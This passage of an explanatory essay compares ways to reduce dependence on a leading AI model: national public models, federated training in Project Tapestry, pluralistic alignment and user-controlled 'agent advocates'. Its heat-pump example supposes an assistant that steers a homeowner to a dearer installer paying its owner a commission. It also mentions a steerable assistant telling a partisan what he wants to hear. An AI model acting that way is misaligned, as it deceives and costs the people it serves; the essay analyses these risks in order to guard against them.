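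Antoine Bosselut of EPFL described the project to other model builders in Paris in May 2026. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, the Swiss team had emphasised using data responsibly and covering many languages. He advised a coalition to have a purpose beyond producing another model, to keep expectations modest, and to build data collection and testing methods that would also serve the second and third models.

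That last piece of advice is about cost. Suppose a public model is 12 months behind the leader when it is released, and its makers need 18 months to produce the next one. If the leader keeps improving at the same pace, the public model will be 30 months behind by the time its replacement arrives. A government that pays for one model and then stops will soon have an obsolete model.

India has spent more visibly. BharatGen is a non-profit consortium of laboratories at nine institutes, which the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay set up in December 2024. Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer* reports that BharatGen received ₹1,058.82 crore (about $122 million) from the government's $1.2 billion AI programme, and access to 1,400 graphics processors. The consortium has trained Param-2, a model with 17 billion parameters, from scratch, and wants to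 reach 70 to 100 billion next and eventually a trillion. According to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*, about ten months passed between the government programme's first selection of companies, in April 2025, and its first public models. Reaction in Indian industry has been mixed.

Interest in such models grew after 12 June 2026, when the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's latest models. India can keep running Param-2 whatever the US government decides. Param-2 was also trained from scratch, so it didn't inherit errors from another model's weights, though it may have learned some of the same errors from the same web pages. A ministry would have to test for shared errors, as with any other pair of models.

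A public model can be a useful check on commercial ones even if few people choose it over ChatGPT. The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations that promotes open AI, argues that people won't adopt a national model in large numbers if it is significantly worse than the leading ones, which is probably true. But a regulator could still put its fifty daily questions to the public model alongside the commercial ones, and newspapers could report the differences.

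Public money brings its own risk, as it does for state-owned media. A ministry that pays a laboratory's bills could ask it to play down a scandal. Fixed funding for several years, an independent board and published training data would make that harder, as would letting a university in another country run a copy of the system and compare its answers with the official version's.

### Training together without pooling data

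Most countries can't afford a leading model alone, and many can't legally send their hospital or court records abroad to help train a joint one. Federated training lets them train a model together while each keeps its data at home. LeCun is promoting this approach through Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance launched in April 2026. It works in rounds:

1. A central team gives every partner a copy of the same base model.
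2. Each partner trains its copy on its own data, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.
3. The partners send back their changes to the weights but keep the data.
4. The central team checks the changes, merges them into the shared model and sends the new version to everyone.

A single weight, out of the billions in a model, is enough to show how merging works. Suppose a weight starts at 2.00, and training moves it to 2.30 in India and 2.10 in Australia. The average change is 0.20, so the weight becomes 2.20 in the shared model. If the team gives India's change three times as much influence because India used three times as much text, the weight becomes 2.25. The formula therefore determines whose data counts most, so small countries have good reason to care which one is used.

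Each partner can then train the shared model further and own the resulting version. Christopher Nguyen, the project's chief architect, calls the principle "anti-capture", meaning that nobody should be able to take the model away from a partner because a company has changed its strategy.

In September 2026 AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* announced its first results. Four sites, one in India, one in Sydney, one elsewhere in Australia and one in Virginia, had trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data. When the teams merged their copies half as often, with the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse, presumably because the copies had drifted further apart. Unequal computing power also caused problems. The Indian site had more than its Australian partner, so it finished first and took in only a couple of that partner's updates. When one site lost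 its connection, however, the others could carry on.

The teams trained a model further on material from particular cultures. Its answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use didn't change significantly. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026), a press release issued a month later, says the teams had "demonstrated cultural alignment" and omits the second finding, though the project had already published it on its own website. A ministry that buys a culturally adapted model should test it on real letters and lessons, because a questionnaire may make it look better adapted than it is.

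Keeping data at home doesn't guarantee its privacy, because a model can memorise parts of its training text. A patient's record from one country could then turn up in an answer in another. AI Alliance reports that Dean Wampler of IBM, who helps lead the technical design, counts this among the hard problems, along with unequal hardware and the merging.

Tapestry hasn't yet produced a rival to the leading models. It planned to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a leading one from the summer of 2027, if it found enough computing power, data and money. When an interviewer at VivaTech asked LeCun when Tapestry would happen, he said it was already happening, and named the Swiss model, India's BharatGen and K2 from the United Arab Emirates. But separate teams had built those models, so they are better evidence that countries can train their own models than that they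 can train one together.

### Many versions of one mistake

Those separate models may also be more useful for comparison than anything Tapestry produces. Countries that adapt Tapestry's shared base would be in much the same position as the forty banks, towns and health services that fine-tuned one open-weight model. If the base contains a mistake that a country's own data doesn't correct, that country's assistant will repeat it in the local language.

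The shared mistakes may come from outside the consortium. The technical website for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* says the project may begin with an existing open-weight model and move to its own later. In that case, partners who joined to avoid depending on a company's model would start with that company's mistakes.

If Brazil's records contain the right answer about a drug, merging its update may correct the model for everyone. But merging an update from a government that trained its copy on propaganda may spread the slant to everyone too. Tapestry is meant to let reviewers reject an update or undo it later, but they can't spot propaganda by reading a billion small changes to numbers. They would have to ask the model the same questions before and after each merge, and the questions would have to cover the subject of the propaganda.

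The consortium could instead train two bases on different data and let each country use both. If ten partners put in £50 million each, one base would get £500 million, while two would get £250 million each. Each of the two would probably be weaker as a result. One shared base would still give meaningfully more control to a country whose only alternative is a foreign company's assistant. But a regulator assessing how well people can check their answers should count all the versions built on it as one system until tests show otherwise.

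### Three ways for one system to give several answers

Some researchers would rather make a single system show more than one point of view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three ways to do this. Suppose someone asks whether her town should close its high street to cars, and in a survey 50% of residents said yes, 30% said no and 20% said only at weekends.

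An assistant with the first kind of pluralism, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, gives all the reasonable answers at once. It tells her that supporters expect cleaner air, that opponents fear for shops and for people who can't walk far, and that others would try it at weekends.

A steerable assistant answers from a viewpoint that the user chooses. If the user asks how a shopkeeper who depends on deliveries would see an issue, the assistant argues from the shopkeeper's viewpoint and doesn't drift back to its usual opinion.

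A distributional assistant varies its answers, giving each one as often as people in a population would. If 100 people each asked once, about 50 would hear "yes", 30 "no" and 20 "weekends only". A council can use this to try out the wording of a survey, but it is a poor way to advise a resident, who hears one answer and does not know that her neighbour heard another.

The third form is the easiest to score. Suppose the assistant says "yes" 80 times in 100, "no" 15 times and "weekends" 5 times. The differences from the survey are 30, 15 and 15. Half their sum is 30, so 30 of the 100 answers would have to change to match the residents' answers. Testers can score the first form by listing the reasonable views and counting how many appear. For the second, people who hold a view can judge whether the assistant has represented it fairly.

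Sorensen and colleagues reported evidence that the later stages of training make models match the spread of human opinion less well. Peter and colleagues got consistent results when they asked raw and finished models about climate policy. Tapestry's experiment suggests that steering a model is harder than it looks, because the model can give the expected answers on a survey and then behave much as before.

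Each form can also go wrong when it works as intended. If an assistant presents the range of reasonable answers, somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and the assistant will omit any view the developer hasn't heard of. A steerable assistant can keep telling a partisan what he wants to hear. A distributional one would repeat a false belief about a drug in proportion to how many people hold it, so it shouldn't answer questions that have a right answer.

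A dominant assistant that listed three views on the high street would be better than one that gave only its own. But the company that owned it would still choose which views to list, and could remove some before an election without telling anyone. All three views could also rest on the same wrong traffic figures.

### An assistant bound to its user

When an assistant acts for people, it also matters whose interests it serves. Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar, in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), argue for agents that users control rather than agents that serve a platform. They think this would require public access to capable models and computing power that no platform owns, shared technical and safety standards, and rules that stop platforms from blocking these agents.

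Suppose two heat-pump installers offer a homeowner equally good work, one for £12,000 and the other for £11,400. The more expensive installer pays a £300 commission to the company that owns her AI assistant. If the assistant steers her to that installer, the company earns £300 and she spends an extra £600. An AI advocate funded only by a flat fee of £5 a month has no such reason to prefer either installer.

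The law already has a model for this: a solicitor must put the client's interests first and can't secretly take money from the other side. A similar duty could forbid an assistant from taking undisclosed commissions, require it to record the options it rejected, and let the user take that record to another provider. A court could then compare what the assistant did with what it had promised. Without the record, it would be almost impossible for the homeowner to prove that the £11,400 firm had been an option.

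A loyal advocate can still be wrong, and if most advocates ran on the leader's model, they would all be wrong about the same things. An advocate would protect users better if it put important questions to two separately trained models and showed the user where they differed. People may not want to pay £5 a month for an advocate when a platform gives away an assistant that takes commissions, so poorer users could end up with the free one. An advocate's duty to its user can also hurt everyone else, for example if a million advocates each file a speculative claim with the same benefits office.

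It isn't obvious what loyalty requires, either. Suppose a man asks his assistant to find articles proving that vaccines are dangerous. If the assistant obeys, it leaves him worse informed, but if it overrules him, it has started to decide what is good for him. A sensible compromise might be to find the articles and also tell him the main evidence against them, as a good solicitor would with a client set on a hopeless case.

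### Who controls what

Some of these measures can be combined. For instance, an advocate could use a public model as its second source. The table shows, for each measure separately, who would hold the power and whether people would gain an answer independent of the leader's.

| Measure | Main cost | Who controls the original training | Who controls the assistant in use | Is it independent of the leader? |
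|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a published open-weight model | Computers and staff to run it | The company that published it | Whoever runs the copy | Only if its developer didn't build it from the leader's model or answers |
| Public model trained from scratch | Training, repeated for every new version | A publicly funded laboratory, and perhaps the government behind it | The laboratory, and anyone else who runs a copy | Probably more than the others, but shared web text can still cause shared errors |
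| Federated training | Training, divided among the partners, plus the work of merging | The consortium, and especially the team that merges the updates | Each partner, for its own version | Possibly, but the partners' versions aren't independent of one another |
| Pluralistic alignment of the leader's system | Extra training and testing | The leader | The leader | No |
| Agent advocate | A subscription or public subsidy | Whichever company supplies its model | The user, or a provider with a legal duty to her | Only if it uses a model other than the leader's |
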